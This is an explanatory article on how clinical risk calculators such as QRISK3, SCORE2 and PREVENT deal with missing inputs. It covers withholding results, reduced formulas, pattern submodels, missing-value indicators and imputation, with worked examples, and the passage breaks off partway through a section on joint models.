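# How risk calculators handle missing inputs, and what language models can learn from it

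## What risk calculators need and what can be missing

A risk calculator is a formula that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that they have a condition now or will develop it within some period. Risk calculators are formally called clinical prediction models, and the facts they use, such as age or blood pressure, are called inputs or predictors. For example, EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying shortly after heart surgery, and QRISK estimates the risk of a future heart attack or stroke. Doctors use the result to decide whether to offer a treatment. Every calculator has a fixed list of inputs, but the person filling it in often lacks one, perhaps because the patient has never had a cholesterol test or nobody has taken their blood pressure in years. Designers have handled missing inputs in several ways, and the choice can change which treatment a patient gets.

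### From inputs to a decision

Many calculators use the logistic formula, which Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods across the Stages of Producing Clinical Prediction Models*, take as their standard case:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ)))

Here x₁ to xₚ are the p inputs for one patient. The b's are weights that the developers estimated from earlier patients' records, with b₀ as a starting constant. The weighted sum can be any number, positive or negative, and the rest of the formula converts it to a probability between 0 and 1.

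For example, an invented calculator with two inputs might have a b₀ of −7.5 and weights of 0.06 per year of age and 0.015 per mmHg of systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading). A 55-year-old with a systolic pressure of 140 has a sum of −7.5 + 3.3 + 2.1 = −2.1, which gives a risk of 10.9%. With a pressure of 120, the same person's risk is 8.3%.

Whether that difference matters depends on the decision threshold, the risk at or above which a guideline recommends some action. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells doctors to offer atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering statin, to people whose ten-year risk is 10% or more. If the invented calculator had the same threshold, the 55-year-old would cross it at a blood pressure of about 134. If the reading were missing, the formula would have no term for "unknown", and a program that treated the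 blank as a blood pressure of zero would compute a risk of 1.5%.

Treatment thresholds are flexible. NICE also tells doctors not to rule out a statin below 10% if the patient has an informed preference for one, or if there is concern that the score underestimates the risk. The 2026 American guideline, which Khan and Eaton summarise in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, recommends drug treatment from a ten-year risk of 5% and calls it reasonable from 3%, after a discussion with the patient. The British and American percentages come from different formulas, so they are not directly comparable.

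### Three calculators for heart disease and stroke

NICE recommends QRISK3 for people aged 25 to 84 without cardiovascular disease. It estimates the risk of a first heart attack or stroke within ten years. The online form has about twenty fields, most of which can be filled in from the patient's answers or medical record. The fields that need a measurement or a blood test are marked "Leave blank if unknown", and QRISK3 fills each blank with a typical value. The site carries a warning against using the online version for direct patient care, for which clinicians need an accredited version inside their own record system. NICE removed its reference to the online version for that reason in October 2025.

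SCORE2, the European calculator, predicts the ten-year risk of fatal and non-fatal cardiovascular events in people aged 40 to 69 without previous cardiovascular disease or diabetes. It needs few inputs, but one of them is the region where the person lives. *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms* (SCORE2 working group and ESC Cardiovascular Risk Collaboration, 2021) sorts European countries into four regions by their death rates from cardiovascular disease. It adjusts the formula for each region to improve its calibration, meaning the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often events occur. Take a 50-year-old male smoker whose total cholesterol is 5.5 mmol/L, with 1.3 of that as HDL, and whose systolic reading is 140. His estimated risk is 5.9% in a low-risk country and 14.0% in a very high-risk one. The European Society of Cardiology's latest lipid guidance, announced in August 2025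 (ESC, 2025), recommends SCORE2 and a sister version for older people.

PREVENT, from the American Heart Association, predicts more than the other two calculators. It estimates the risk of total cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, over 10 and 30 years, and has separate equations for heart failure and for disease caused by clogged arteries. Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, built and tested it on data from 6.6 million American adults aged 30 to 79. The association's *PREVENT Equations Frequently Asked Questions* lists eleven required inputs and three optional ones.

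| Calculator | From questions or records | From a physical measurement | From a laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK3 | Age, sex, ethnicity, postcode, smoking, diabetes, family history, and a list of other diagnoses and drugs | Systolic blood pressure, its variation between readings, height and weight | Ratio of total to HDL cholesterol |
| SCORE2 | Age, sex, smoking, risk region | Systolic blood pressure | Total and HDL cholesterol |
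| PREVENT | Age, sex, smoking, diabetes, use of blood pressure drugs, use of lipid-lowering drugs; optional: deprivation index of the zip code | Systolic blood pressure, body mass index | Total and HDL cholesterol, kidney filtration rate; optional: long-term blood sugar (HbA1c), albumin in urine |

QRISK3 and SCORE2 model the time until a first event instead of using the logistic formula, and the weights of some inputs change with age. Both still compute weighted sums, so a blank input also leaves a term missing.

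A person at home can usually answer the questions, and may own a scale and a blood pressure cuff, but few people know their kidney filtration rate. Even a fully completed form can have a missing value. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease from laboratory results, so a "no" to that question may mean that the tests came back normal or that nobody ever ran them.

### Development, validation and the point of use

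Values can be missing at any of three stages. During development, statisticians estimate the weights from data on past patients. During validation, they apply the finished formula to other patients and compare its predictions with those patients' known outcomes. At the point of use, also called deployment, a clinician applies the formula to one new patient.

Much of the data used to develop a risk calculator can be missing. Among the 7.9 million people in the English general-practice records behind QRISK3, only 28.5% of women and 24.6% of men had values for all four of body mass index, cholesterol ratio, systolic pressure and smoking.

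Developers have decent tools for handling gaps in the data they use to build a calculator. They can drop everyone who has a gap, which statisticians call complete case analysis, but this leaves a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative sample. Or they can use multiple imputation, where they draw several plausible values for each gap from a model of how the inputs are related. This produces several slightly different complete datasets. They then fit the calculator to each one and combine the results. The imputation model has to include the outcome. People who later had a heart attack tended to have higher cholesterol, and imputed values that ignored this would weaken the link between cholesterol and heart attacks that the developers want to measure.

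Little of this carries over to the clinic. The outcome is what the doctor is trying to predict, so imputation cannot use it. There is also only one patient, which rules out direct use of the standard development methods, as Hoogland, van Barreveld and colleagues (2020) point out in *Handling missing predictor values when validating and applying a prediction model to new patients*. One patient's data cannot show how cholesterol varies with age. The original dataset could, but the clinic usually has no access to it. Dropping incomplete cases is a reasonable option during development, but in the clinic it would leave the patient without a prediction.

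A developer can avoid some of this problem by publishing a method for filling in missing inputs along with the calculator. But according to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide for researchers who test calculators on new patients, the developers of most existing models did not specify or even consider what to do when inputs are missing at the point of use.

### Why the value is missing

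How much harm a gap does depends partly on its cause, which statisticians call the missingness mechanism. They distinguish three.

A value is missing completely at random if the chance that it is missing does not depend on the patient. The values that remain are a fair sample of all values. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, a review of research methods, gives the example of a dropped test tube.

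Data are "missing at random", as opposed to "missing completely at random", when the chance of a gap depends on other facts, but only on facts that somebody recorded. In the same review's example, younger people are less likely to have a blood pressure reading and also tend to have lower blood pressure. The missing values are therefore lower on average than the recorded ones, and filling the gaps with the overall average would overestimate them. Among people of the same age, missing and recorded values are alike, so anyone who knows the patient's age can correct for the difference. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, explain the distinction through an imagined conversation between a researcher and a statistician. They wrote it because researchers who misread the term were avoiding multiple imputation in cases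 where it would have been useful.

A value is missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, or on something else that nobody recorded. *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data for Clinical Prediction Models* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who does not order a lactate test, a blood test used in severely ill patients, because they expect a normal result. The missing result then suggests that the patient looked fairly well. A gap can also suggest an abnormal value. People with high blood pressure may miss appointments because of headaches, in which case a missing reading suggests a high one.

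Researchers cannot tell from the recorded data alone whether values are missing at random or not at random, because they would need the missing values to check. The reason values are missing can also change between a calculator's development and its use. A family doctor may skip the cholesterol test for someone who looks healthy, while a visitor to a website may leave the box blank because they don't know the number. An adjustment that suited the doctor's patients could then give the visitor a misleading estimate.

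The mechanism may matter less for prediction than this suggests. Digitale and colleagues took records of 1,220 intubations in a children's intensive care unit and filled every gap to make a complete dataset. They then deleted values in three different amounts under five mechanisms, three of which were different strengths of "not at random". The amount of missing data affected the accuracy of the predictions more than the mechanism did. But nurses in this unit make their assessments at least every four hours, so a recent reading was usually available. That would not be the case for a calculator used once a year for each patient.

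### Four responses to a blank

Take the invented calculator again, and the 55-year-old with no blood pressure reading. Its designer has four options.

A calculator can withhold its estimate when an input is missing. PREVENT does this if any of its eleven required inputs is missing or outside the permitted range, so the 55-year-old gets no estimate until someone measures their blood pressure.

The calculator can switch to a formula that needs fewer inputs, here one fitted on age alone. PREVENT does this for its optional inputs, which have their own add-on equations. Pattern submodels generalize the approach by using a separate formula for each combination of available inputs. Two inputs require four formulas, including one for patients with neither input. Each further input doubles the number, so twenty inputs require more than a million.

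The calculator can fill in a value, which statisticians call imputation. If the average blood pressure for people of this age were 130, the calculator would use that figure and report a risk of 9.5%. That is just under the 10% threshold, so the patient would not be offered a statin, and no one could tell from the reported risk that it was based partly on a guess.

The calculator can also report a range. Blood pressures between 110 and 160 give risks between 7.2% and 14.2%, and the threshold falls within that range. Multiple imputation refines this approach by weighting the possible values by how plausible they are. Nijman, Groenhof and colleagues (2021) tested it for real-time use in *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values improved the application of prediction models*, and about 95% of its intervals contained the true value, as intended.

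*Missing data was handled inconsistently in UK prediction models* (Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 models that NICE recommends. At the point of use, 57% of them required complete data and 43% allowed gaps. Only three handled missing data consistently from development through to use. The review found six strategies, including treating "missing" as its own category and assuming that an unrecorded risk factor is absent. About half of the articles (52% of those on development and 48% of those on validation) did not report how they handled missing data, so a few more of the 23 models may have been consistent.

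This inconsistency makes published accuracy figures hard to trust. If researchers excluded every patient with missing data when they validated a calculator, but a clinic fills in missing values with averages, the reported accuracy describes a procedure the clinic doesn't follow. In simulations that Tsvetanova and colleagues published in 2025, combinations of methods in common use gave biased estimates of how well a calculator would perform.

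People now ask language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, similar questions. Someone might ask whether to start a statin and give their age and cholesterol but not their blood pressure, or ask whether to accept a job offer without saying what they earn now. The model often answers anyway. A conversation has no fixed list of inputs, so no empty box shows the person or the model which facts are missing.

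## Refusing to calculate, or using a model that needs fewer inputs

A calculator that gives no estimate when an input is missing avoids presenting a guess as a result. But the patient then leaves without an estimate, and under some guidelines the estimate determines whether a doctor offers treatment. A calculator can instead use a second formula that needs fewer inputs. PREVENT gives no estimate if a required input is missing, but if an optional input is missing, it uses a formula that doesn't need it.

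### Mandatory fields, ranges and eligibility

A risk calculator gives no result if a mandatory field is blank, if a value is outside the range that the developers studied, or if the person is ineligible regardless of their values. For example, PREVENT covers people aged 30 to 79 with no history of cardiovascular disease, and it accepts a body mass index (BMI) from 18.5 to 39.9. According to the American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Quickstart Guide*, the equations are not valid for people who are outside these limits or lack a required value.

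These limits exist for different reasons. PREVENT predicts a first event, so it doesn't apply to someone who has already had a heart attack. Estimating the risk of a first event still makes sense for someone with a BMI of 42, and the American Heart Association allows clinicians to enter the nearest permitted value, with a warning that the result may be too high or too low.

Risk formulas have no built-in limits on their inputs, so programmers have to add them, and they choose different ones. The PREVENT equations accept systolic pressures up to 200 mmHg, but Mayer, in *An Implementation of the PREVENT and Pooled Cohort Equations*, sets the limit at 180 because a higher reading is a more urgent problem than ten-year risk. When Mayer's program withholds an estimate, it lists the inputs that caused the problem, so the user knows what to measure or correct.

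*Calculate AHA PREVENT Risk (full model)* (Luther, 2025), another program for the same equations, replaces a missing BMI with zero. This doesn't affect most of the estimates, which don't use BMI, but someone who asks for their heart failure risk without entering a BMI gets a figure computed for a person whose BMI is zero. The program also treats people as non-smokers without diabetes unless the user enters otherwise.

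### Withholding part of the result

MDCalc's web version of the calculator, *Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease EVENTs (PREVENT)*, is less strict about BMI than the official one. If the BMI is out of range, it leaves out only the heart failure estimate and reports the others, because only the heart failure equation uses BMI (Krishnan, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*).

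The difference matters to a patient with a BMI of 42 who is deciding whether to take a statin. The 2026 American guideline bases that decision on the risk of disease caused by clogged arteries. The official calculator withholds that risk because the patient's BMI is out of range, even though the equation for it doesn't include BMI. The stricter rule is still defensible, since nobody has validated any of the equations for people that heavy. It is harder to defend when a patient's BMI is unrecorded, because most such patients are probably within the range.

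Partial results could also help patients without a cholesterol test. The heart failure equation doesn't use cholesterol, so a calculator could in principle report the risk of heart failure and withhold the other risks.

### Patients without an estimate

Withholding an estimate works well when the missing input is easy to get. A blood pressure reading takes a few minutes, and a blank result may prompt someone to take one. Withholding an estimate also does little harm when the decision doesn't depend on it. For example, American guidelines recommend drug treatment for a blood pressure of 140/90 or more, regardless of calculated risk.

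Laboratory results are harder to get. *AI-powered retinal imaging for early ASCVD risk stratification*, a study of 1,461 patients, had no PREVENT score for 237 of them (16%), mainly because their kidney filtration rate or cholesterol values were missing. *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice* (Hong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 406,230 patients in a North Carolina health system. Only 127,151 had complete data, so PREVENT's own rule would have left the other 69% without an estimate.

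Hong and colleagues then filled the gaps with typical values and tested the equations on everyone. They measured discrimination with the C-index, which is roughly the chance that a formula assigns a higher risk to a person who has an event than to one who doesn't. Including the incomplete records left the C-index at 0.77 for women and lowered it from 0.77 to 0.75 for men. But the equations underestimated risk more with those records included. A clinic that ranks its patients and calls in those at highest risk could accept that, but one that treats everyone above a fixed threshold would miss some people whose true risk is above it.

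The patients without results are not a random sample. *The coverage gap in PREVENT* (Harris, Bilker and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper, cites a study of low-income adults in American states that had not expanded Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. Among those who needed cholesterol monitoring, 93.7% of the insured received it, compared with 72.6% of the uninsured. Having no score also matters more than it used to. A 2026 American guideline uses a PREVENT risk of 7.5% as a threshold for starting two newer classes of drugs, GLP-1-based therapies and SGLT2 inhibitors, in certain adults with type 2 diabetes, and patients without a score can't meet it.

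Harris and colleagues agree that these patients should have the tests, but they point out that this has been the default strategy for decades and many results are still missing. A test can require another appointment, transport, childcare and time off work. They propose a calculator that needs no laboratory values, for use when PREVENT can't give an estimate. It would mainly identify patients who need tests soon, since some treatments require a blood test anyway. For example, a doctor should not start an ACE inhibitor, a common blood pressure drug, without checking the patient's creatinine and potassium.

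Harris and colleagues also link missing laboratory data to PREVENT's underestimates in disadvantaged groups. This part of their argument is weaker because, as they acknowledge, the records used to develop PREVENT may omit some heart attacks and strokes, especially in those groups. Those omissions would make the estimates too low even for patients with complete laboratory results. A formula without laboratory inputs would have the same fault if its developers used the same records.

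Another weakness of mandatory fields is that they only check whether the user has entered an acceptable number. A clinician who wants a result can type in 130 for a blood pressure that nobody measured. The invented calculator from the previous section would then give the 55-year-old a risk of 9.5%, the same as if the program had filled in the average. But the record would now contain a false measurement that the next reader would have no reason to doubt.

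### PREVENT's five formulas

PREVENT uses different formulas depending on which of three inputs are available: long-term blood sugar (HbA1c), albumin in the urine, and the deprivation index of the patient's zip code. The American Heart Association made these inputs optional because not everyone needs the tests and the values may not be routinely available. PREVENT has a base formula with none of them, one formula for each optional input on its own, and a full formula with all three.

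Three optional inputs can be present or absent in eight combinations. The five formulas cover all but the three combinations in which the patient has exactly two of the inputs. MDCalc asks users to choose the formula and has no instruction for this case. Mayer's program uses the full formula and treats the third input as missing. This works because the published equations contain a term for a missing optional input (Khan, Coresh and colleagues, 2023, *Novel Prediction Equations for Absolute Risk Assessment of Total Cardiovascular Disease*).

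Luther's code shows how the term works. For HbA1c, the full formula adds one of two quantities to the weighted sum:

- if the value is known, b × (HbA1c − 5.3)
- if the value is missing, a constant m

The weight b differs between people with and without diabetes. At an HbA1c of 5.3% the first quantity is zero, so m represents how much the risk of untested patients differed from that of similar people with an HbA1c of 5.3%. Statisticians call this a missing-value indicator. The developers estimate m along with the other weights, from records that include untested patients.

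The invented calculator could have a term like this for blood pressure. The calculator normally adds 0.015 times the systolic pressure. Suppose its developers found that a constant of 1.8 fitted patients with no reading. The 55-year-old's sum would be −7.5 + 3.3 + 1.8 = −2.4, or a risk of 8.3%. Dividing 1.8 by 0.015 gives 120, so the constant has the same effect as filling in a pressure of 120. If the average among measured patients of that age is 130, the constant implies that unmeasured patients were healthier than average.

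### How much the optional inputs change

On average, the optional inputs add little. When Khan and colleagues added all three to the base formula, the C-index rose by 0.004 for women and 0.005 for men.

Averages conceal large differences for a few patients. Wilson, Sussman and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates Using Enhanced PREVENT Equations*, calculated ten-year risk with and without HbA1c and urine albumin for 8,293 participants in a national health survey. The two estimates were within 5 percentage points of each other for 99% of people without diabetes and 82% of people with it. The gaps were much larger for people with very abnormal results:

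| Group | Mean risk, base formula | Mean risk with HbA1c and urine albumin |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c of 9% or more | 11.8% | 17.8% |
| Urine albumin-creatinine ratio of 300 mg/g or more | 23.4% | 36.1% |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the extra inputs are useful in diabetes and offer little benefit otherwise. That seems right for the size of the estimates, but a difference of less than 5 points can still change a treatment decision. If one formula puts a patient's risk at 6% and the other at 9%, the estimates count as agreeing, even though only the second is above the 7.5% threshold. The 99% agreement rate is therefore not the share of people whose treatment would stay the same.

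Krishnan and colleagues took a hypothetical 50-year-old woman with average values for everything else and varied one optional input at a time. Her ten-year risk ranged only from 1.6% to 2.0% across the deprivation index, which is based on zip code. If she had diabetes, it ranged from 3.6% to 10.2% depending on her HbA1c. Leaving out her zip code would therefore hardly change her estimate, but if she had diabetes, leaving out her HbA1c could change whether the estimate reaches 7.5%.

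The base formula is therefore a good substitute for most people but a poor one for those with severely abnormal values that nobody has measured. Doctors are supposed to find these people by testing patients with diabetes or kidney disease, but Krishnan and colleagues report that urine albumin testing is substantially underused even in patients who need it.

### Formulas for patients without laboratory tests

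PREVENT has no smaller formula for patients who lack a required input, but some other calculators can estimate risk without inputs of similar importance. The fracture calculator FRAX, for example, can do so without bone density. *Multimorbidity and cardiovascular prevention in primary care*, a New Zealand study, used national records that did not consistently include blood pressure, BMI or cholesterol, so the researchers switched to equations based on what the records did contain, including age, neighborhood deprivation, hospital admissions and dispensed drugs.

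*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (Harris, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a formula that needs no laboratory tests, for a group that rarely has them. The formula still required a blood pressure reading, and the researchers excluded 761 patients who had none. They considered predicting the missing readings from the patients' other data, but the predictions would have been uncertain by about 37 mmHg in either direction.

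A formula that leaves out laboratory tests loses information. Harris and colleagues note that it would treat two people with a BMI of 28 the same even if one has an LDL cholesterol of 90 mg/dL and the other 190. They accept that the formula would underestimate the risk of some people with undiagnosed problems.

The choice of patient records also matters. The easiest approach is to take patients with complete results, delete the laboratory columns and fit a smaller formula to what remains. Harris and colleagues object that the clinic would use this formula for people who don't get tested, even though it was fitted only to people who do. They want developers to include both groups and to report accuracy separately for patients who lack results.

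### A formula for every combination

Pattern submodels extend this idea by using a separate formula for each group of patients who lack the same inputs. For the invented calculator, which has two inputs, the developers sort their past patients into four groups: those with both age and blood pressure recorded, only age, only blood pressure, and neither. They fit a formula to each group, using only the inputs that group has. The formula for the last group has no inputs, so it gives everyone in that group the same risk. For a new patient, the program checks which inputs are available and applies the matching formula.

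Pattern submodels don't require anyone to guess a missing value, and they can cope with values that are missing not at random. If doctors skip the reading for people who look healthy, the age-only formula is fitted to those people and gives suitably lower risks. Tsvetanova and colleagues note that these submodels have performed well under various missingness mechanisms.

The difficulty is the number of formulas. P inputs require 2^P of them, so ten inputs require 1,024 and PREVENT's fourteen would require 16,384.

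Many of these formulas would have almost no data behind them. Suppose developers have 100,000 patients and ten inputs, and each input is missing for 10% of patients, independently of the others. About 35,000 patients have every input. Only about 48 are missing a particular set of three inputs and have the other seven. If 5% of patients have a heart attack, two or three of those 48 would have one, which is far too few to estimate seven weights. For a particular set of five missing inputs, the expected number of patients is less than one.

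In practice, missing inputs tend to occur together. Total and HDL cholesterol usually come from the same blood sample, so few patients have one without the other. Developers can skip combinations of missing inputs that hardly ever occur, but they still need a fallback for patients who have one of those combinations.

Developers can also let the formulas share information. They write each weight as a common value plus an adjustment for the particular combination:

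weight of age in combination k = shared weight + adjustment for k

The fitting procedure penalizes large adjustments to the shared weights. Combinations of tests with thousands of patients can then depart from those weights where the data support it, while a combination with 48 patients stays close to them. This assumes that age affects risk in a similar way whichever tests a person has had. Where that is wrong, the rare combinations get poor estimates.

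Developers can also train a model to avoid missing inputs by penalizing it whenever it needs a value that a patient in the training data doesn't have. A decision tree, which checks one input at a time, might then check cholesterol only after earlier inputs have narrowed the patients to a group that has usually had the test. The model may be less accurate for patients with complete data, since it sometimes uses a more commonly available input instead of the most predictive one.

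### When the absence of a test is informative

Missing-value indicators and pattern submodels both use a test's absence as information about the patient. Harris and colleagues recommend doing this deliberately, with an input that records whether laboratory results are available.

A missing test can suggest good or poor health, depending on why nobody did it. A constant such as m combines all the reasons tests were missing from the developers' records, in proportion to how often each occurred.

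The constant becomes wrong when the reasons for missing readings change. In the invented calculator, the constant of 1.8 came from patients whose doctors had skipped a reading because the patients looked well. Suppose a second clinic adopts the calculator, and its patients lack readings because they can't afford visits. If their systolic pressure is typically 145, a 55-year-old there has a risk of 11.7%. The program still reports 8.3%, so the patient falls below the 10% threshold for a statin. A formula for patients without a reading would make the same error if its developers had fitted it to the first clinic's patients.

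A calculator can change the testing habits it depends on. Krishnan and colleagues say one benefit of PREVENT is that its optional fields may encourage doctors to order urine albumin tests. If doctors respond by testing more of their high-risk patients, the people who remain untested will be healthier than the untested people in the original records. The constant for a missing result would then be too high for them until someone re-estimated it from newer records.

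## Filling in the missing value

Imputation lets a calculator keep its original formula and still give every patient an estimate. The simplest methods treat a missing risk factor as absent or a missing test result as normal. More complex ones predict the value from the patient's other inputs, or draw several plausible values. The methods need different amounts of data and software at the point of use, and they can put the same patient on different sides of a treatment threshold.

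### Three estimates for one patient

Suppose a calculator asks about family history of a disease, and an adopted patient doesn't know the answer. The calculator's weighted sum, called the log-odds, is −3 for this patient without a family history and −1 with one. The logistic formula converts these to risks of 4.7% and 26.9%. Among patients whose other inputs are similar, 30% have a family history.

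| How the calculator handles the blank | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes no family history | Log-odds of −3 | 4.7% |
| Plugs in the average input, 0.3 | Log-odds of −3 + (2 × 0.3) = −2.4 | 8.3% |
| Averages the two risks | (0.7 × 4.7%) + (0.3 × 26.9%) | 11.4% |

If the threshold for treatment is 10%, only the last method leads to treatment, although the facts about the patient are the same each time.

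Of the three figures, only 11.4% matches the rate of disease among these patients. Out of 1,000 of them, about 33 of the 700 without a family history have the disease, as do about 81 of the 300 with one, for a total of 114. The 8.3% comes from entering family history as 0.3, a value no actual patient has.

Plugging in the average gives the wrong risk because the logistic formula is a curve, and at low risks it gets steeper as the log-odds rise. Starting from −2.4, a move down to −3 lowers the risk by 3.6 percentage points, while a move up to −1 raises it by 18.6 points. The first applies to 70% of patients and the second to 30%, so the increases outweigh the decreases by about 3 points, which is the gap between 8.3% and 11.4%. On a straight line they would cancel out. Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality. Above a risk of 50% the curve bends the other way, and plugging in the average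 tends to overestimate the risk. Most calculators used for prevention deal with risks well below 50%, where plugging in the average tends to underestimate it.

The size of the gap is roughly

½ × p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) × b² × v

where p is the risk at the average input, b is the input's weight, and v is the variance of the input among similar patients (the square of its standard deviation). For the family history, this gives 2.7 points, close to the true gap of 3.1. For blood pressure in the invented calculator from the first section, with a weight of 0.015 and a standard deviation of about 19 mmHg, it gives only 0.3 points. Plugging in an average blood pressure is therefore almost as good as averaging the risks, but plugging in an average for a strong yes-or-no risk factor can be badly wrong.

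A developer could get 11.4% by filling in a blank family history with 0.47 instead of 0.3. But 0.47 is correct only for patients whose other inputs give the same starting risk. For a patient whose log-odds were −1 without a family history and +1 with one, the correct value would be 0.31.

### Assuming that the finding is absent or normal

A risk calculator can count an unrecorded risk factor as absent or an unmeasured value as normal, which requires no extra information. Intensive care scores often do this. APACHE II, which grades how ill a patient is, adds up points for abnormal values of twelve measurements from the first 24 hours in intensive care. By convention, a missing measurement gets zero points, the same as a normal one. If a patient's blood has a pH of 7.20 but nobody tests it, the score is three points lower than it would be with the test.

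It is fairly safe to assume that a missing value is normal in a well-equipped intensive care unit, where staff measure most things and tend to skip a test when they expect a normal result. The assumption is less safe in a unit that lacks staff or equipment. Hospitals use severity scores to compare their actual deaths with the number expected given how ill their patients were. A hospital that skips tests on very ill patients would have lower scores and fewer expected deaths, so it would seem to perform worse than it does.

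For a yes-or-no risk factor, the harm from assuming it is absent depends mostly on how common the factor is among people with no record of it. If 1% of similar patients had the family history in the example above, instead of 30%, assuming it was absent would still give a risk of 4.7%, and averaging the risks would give 5.0%. Absence is a reasonable default for a rare disease that a doctor would almost certainly have written down, but a poor one for smoking.

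### Using an average

For mean imputation with an overall average, the program stores one number for each input. Suppose the patients whose data was used to build the invented calculator have an average age of 45 and an average systolic pressure of 126 mmHg, and that pressure rises by 0.4 mmHg per year of age. If the program fills in 126 mmHg for the 55-year-old without a reading, it calculates a risk of 9.0%.

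The average for people of the same age is 130, which gives a risk of 9.5%. Using averages by age requires a short table or formula instead of a single number. Developers can also split the averages by, for example, sex and ethnicity, if each group has enough patients with measured values and the new patient's group is known.

Filling in a group average gives the same value to everyone in the group who has no reading, so the invented calculator's result for them depends only on age. At 55 the risk is 9.5%, and at 56 it is 10.1%. With a threshold of 10%, the program would recommend a statin to every 56-year-old without a reading and to no 55-year-old without one, regardless of their actual blood pressure.

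### What QRISK fills in

QRISK replaces missing measurements with averages and assumes that most other missing items are absent. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, write that the calculator replaces a missing measurement with the mean for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity. They applied this to BMI, cholesterol ratio, systolic pressure and its variation. Wambua, Crowe and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model*, set out to copy QRISK3's handling of missing data but used only age and sex, so published accounts disagree about whether the averages also depend on ethnicity.

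Wambua and colleagues also counted patients with no smoking record as non-smokers, patients with no recorded ethnicity as white, and patients with no record of a condition as not having it. They replaced missing deprivation scores with the median.

These defaults affect many people. *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom* (Collins and Altman, 2012) tested an earlier version, QRISK2, on the records of two million patients. About 78% had no recorded cholesterol ratio, and 7% of women and 14% of men had no recorded smoking status. Among the recently pregnant women whom Wambua and colleagues studied, 91% were missing a cholesterol ratio and 18% a smoking status. For most people in both datasets, a QRISK estimate would have used an average cholesterol value.

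The smoking default probably does more harm per patient than the cholesterol one. In QRISK3, a woman of average age who smokes at least 20 cigarettes a day has about 2.3 times the rate of cardiovascular events of an otherwise identical non-smoker. If her smoking status is missing, the default treats her as a non-smoker, and her estimate is less than half what it should be.

The default also lowers estimates on average. Among the women in QRISK3's development data whose smoking status was known, 60% were non-smokers, and the rest were former smokers or smoked various amounts. Weighting each category's rate by its share of these women gives an average 23% higher than the non-smokers' rate. For men, the average is 32% higher. If people without a smoking record smoke about as much as everyone else, treating them all as non-smokers understates their risk by about a fifth for women and a quarter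 for men. That could put someone with a true risk of 11% or 12% below NICE's 10% threshold.

The ethnicity default is easier to defend. QRISK3's developers combined white patients and those with no recorded ethnicity into one group when they fitted the formula, so the default matches how the formula was fitted. It can still be wrong for an individual. Compared with that combined group, the rate of cardiovascular events is about 76% higher for Pakistani women and about a third lower for Black African women when all other inputs are the same.

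QRISK's public website tells users little of this. The form doesn't show what value the calculator will use for a blank measurement. The site describes the result as "the average risk of people with the same risk factors as those entered". If someone leaves the cholesterol field blank, that description suggests an average of the risks of people with different cholesterol ratios, like the 11.4% in the family history example. Instead, QRISK plugs in an average ratio. The difference is small because cholesterol has a modest weight. Averaging the risks would change a result of 10% to about 10.2%. Treating everyone without a smoking record as a non-smoker departs much further from the description.

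In a clinic, nobody may see that a value is missing. QRISK3 includes conditions that the earlier version did not, and clinical systems pull these automatically from the patient's record, according to NHS Health Check, England's program of health checks for middle-aged adults. If a doctor diagnosed migraine but never entered the code for it, the software can't distinguish that patient from one without migraine.

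Other providers can handle the same formula differently. Full Health Medical's *QRISK3®*, a help page for its health-screening software, says the score relies on estimated data if users leave optional fields blank. The software requires the cholesterol ratio but not blood pressure or BMI. A person without a cholesterol test would therefore get a risk estimate from the public website but not from this software.

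### Predicting the value from the other inputs

Regression imputation uses an equation to predict the missing input from the known ones. For the invented calculator, the equation could be

systolic pressure = 108 + 0.4 × age

which gives 130 for a 55-year-old, the same as the average for that age. The method becomes more useful when the equation has more inputs, such as BMI and use of blood pressure drugs. Two people of the same age can then get different values.

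The program has to store an equation for each input that might be missing. If the equation for estimating blood pressure uses BMI, and the patient's BMI is also missing, the program needs another equation that leaves BMI out. With many inputs, the number of equations becomes a problem, as it does with pattern submodels, though a smaller one.

Some inputs are hard to predict from the others. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, an equation based on the patients' other data explained only 11% of the variation in systolic blood pressure. Using the average for every patient would have given a typical error of 19.7 mmHg, the standard deviation of the readings. The equation reduced the error to 18.7 mmHg.

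The typical error of a regression is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of variation that the equation explains. An R² of 0.11 reduces the error by about 6%, and halving it requires an R² of 0.75. For a 55-year-old with a predicted pressure of 130, an error of 18.7 mmHg means the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 93 to 167. In the invented calculator, those pressures correspond to risks of 5.7% and 15.5%.

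The 11% figure may not apply elsewhere, because the researchers were considering whether to fill gaps in their development data and their patients were unusual. An equation that included the patient's own earlier readings would probably do much better. But a first-time visitor to a website has no earlier readings, and a regression on age, sex and smoking may be only slightly better for them than an average.

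### Joint models

A joint model can fill in any combination of missing inputs without a separate equation for each. Developers store each variable's average, variance, and covariance with every other variable, which measures how strongly the two rise and fall together. If the variables follow a multivariate normal distribution (the many-variable version of the bell curve), these numbers are enough to compute the expected values of the missing inputs from the known ones.

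With age and blood pressure, the calculation is

expected pressure = average pressure + (covariance ÷ variance of age) × (age − average age)

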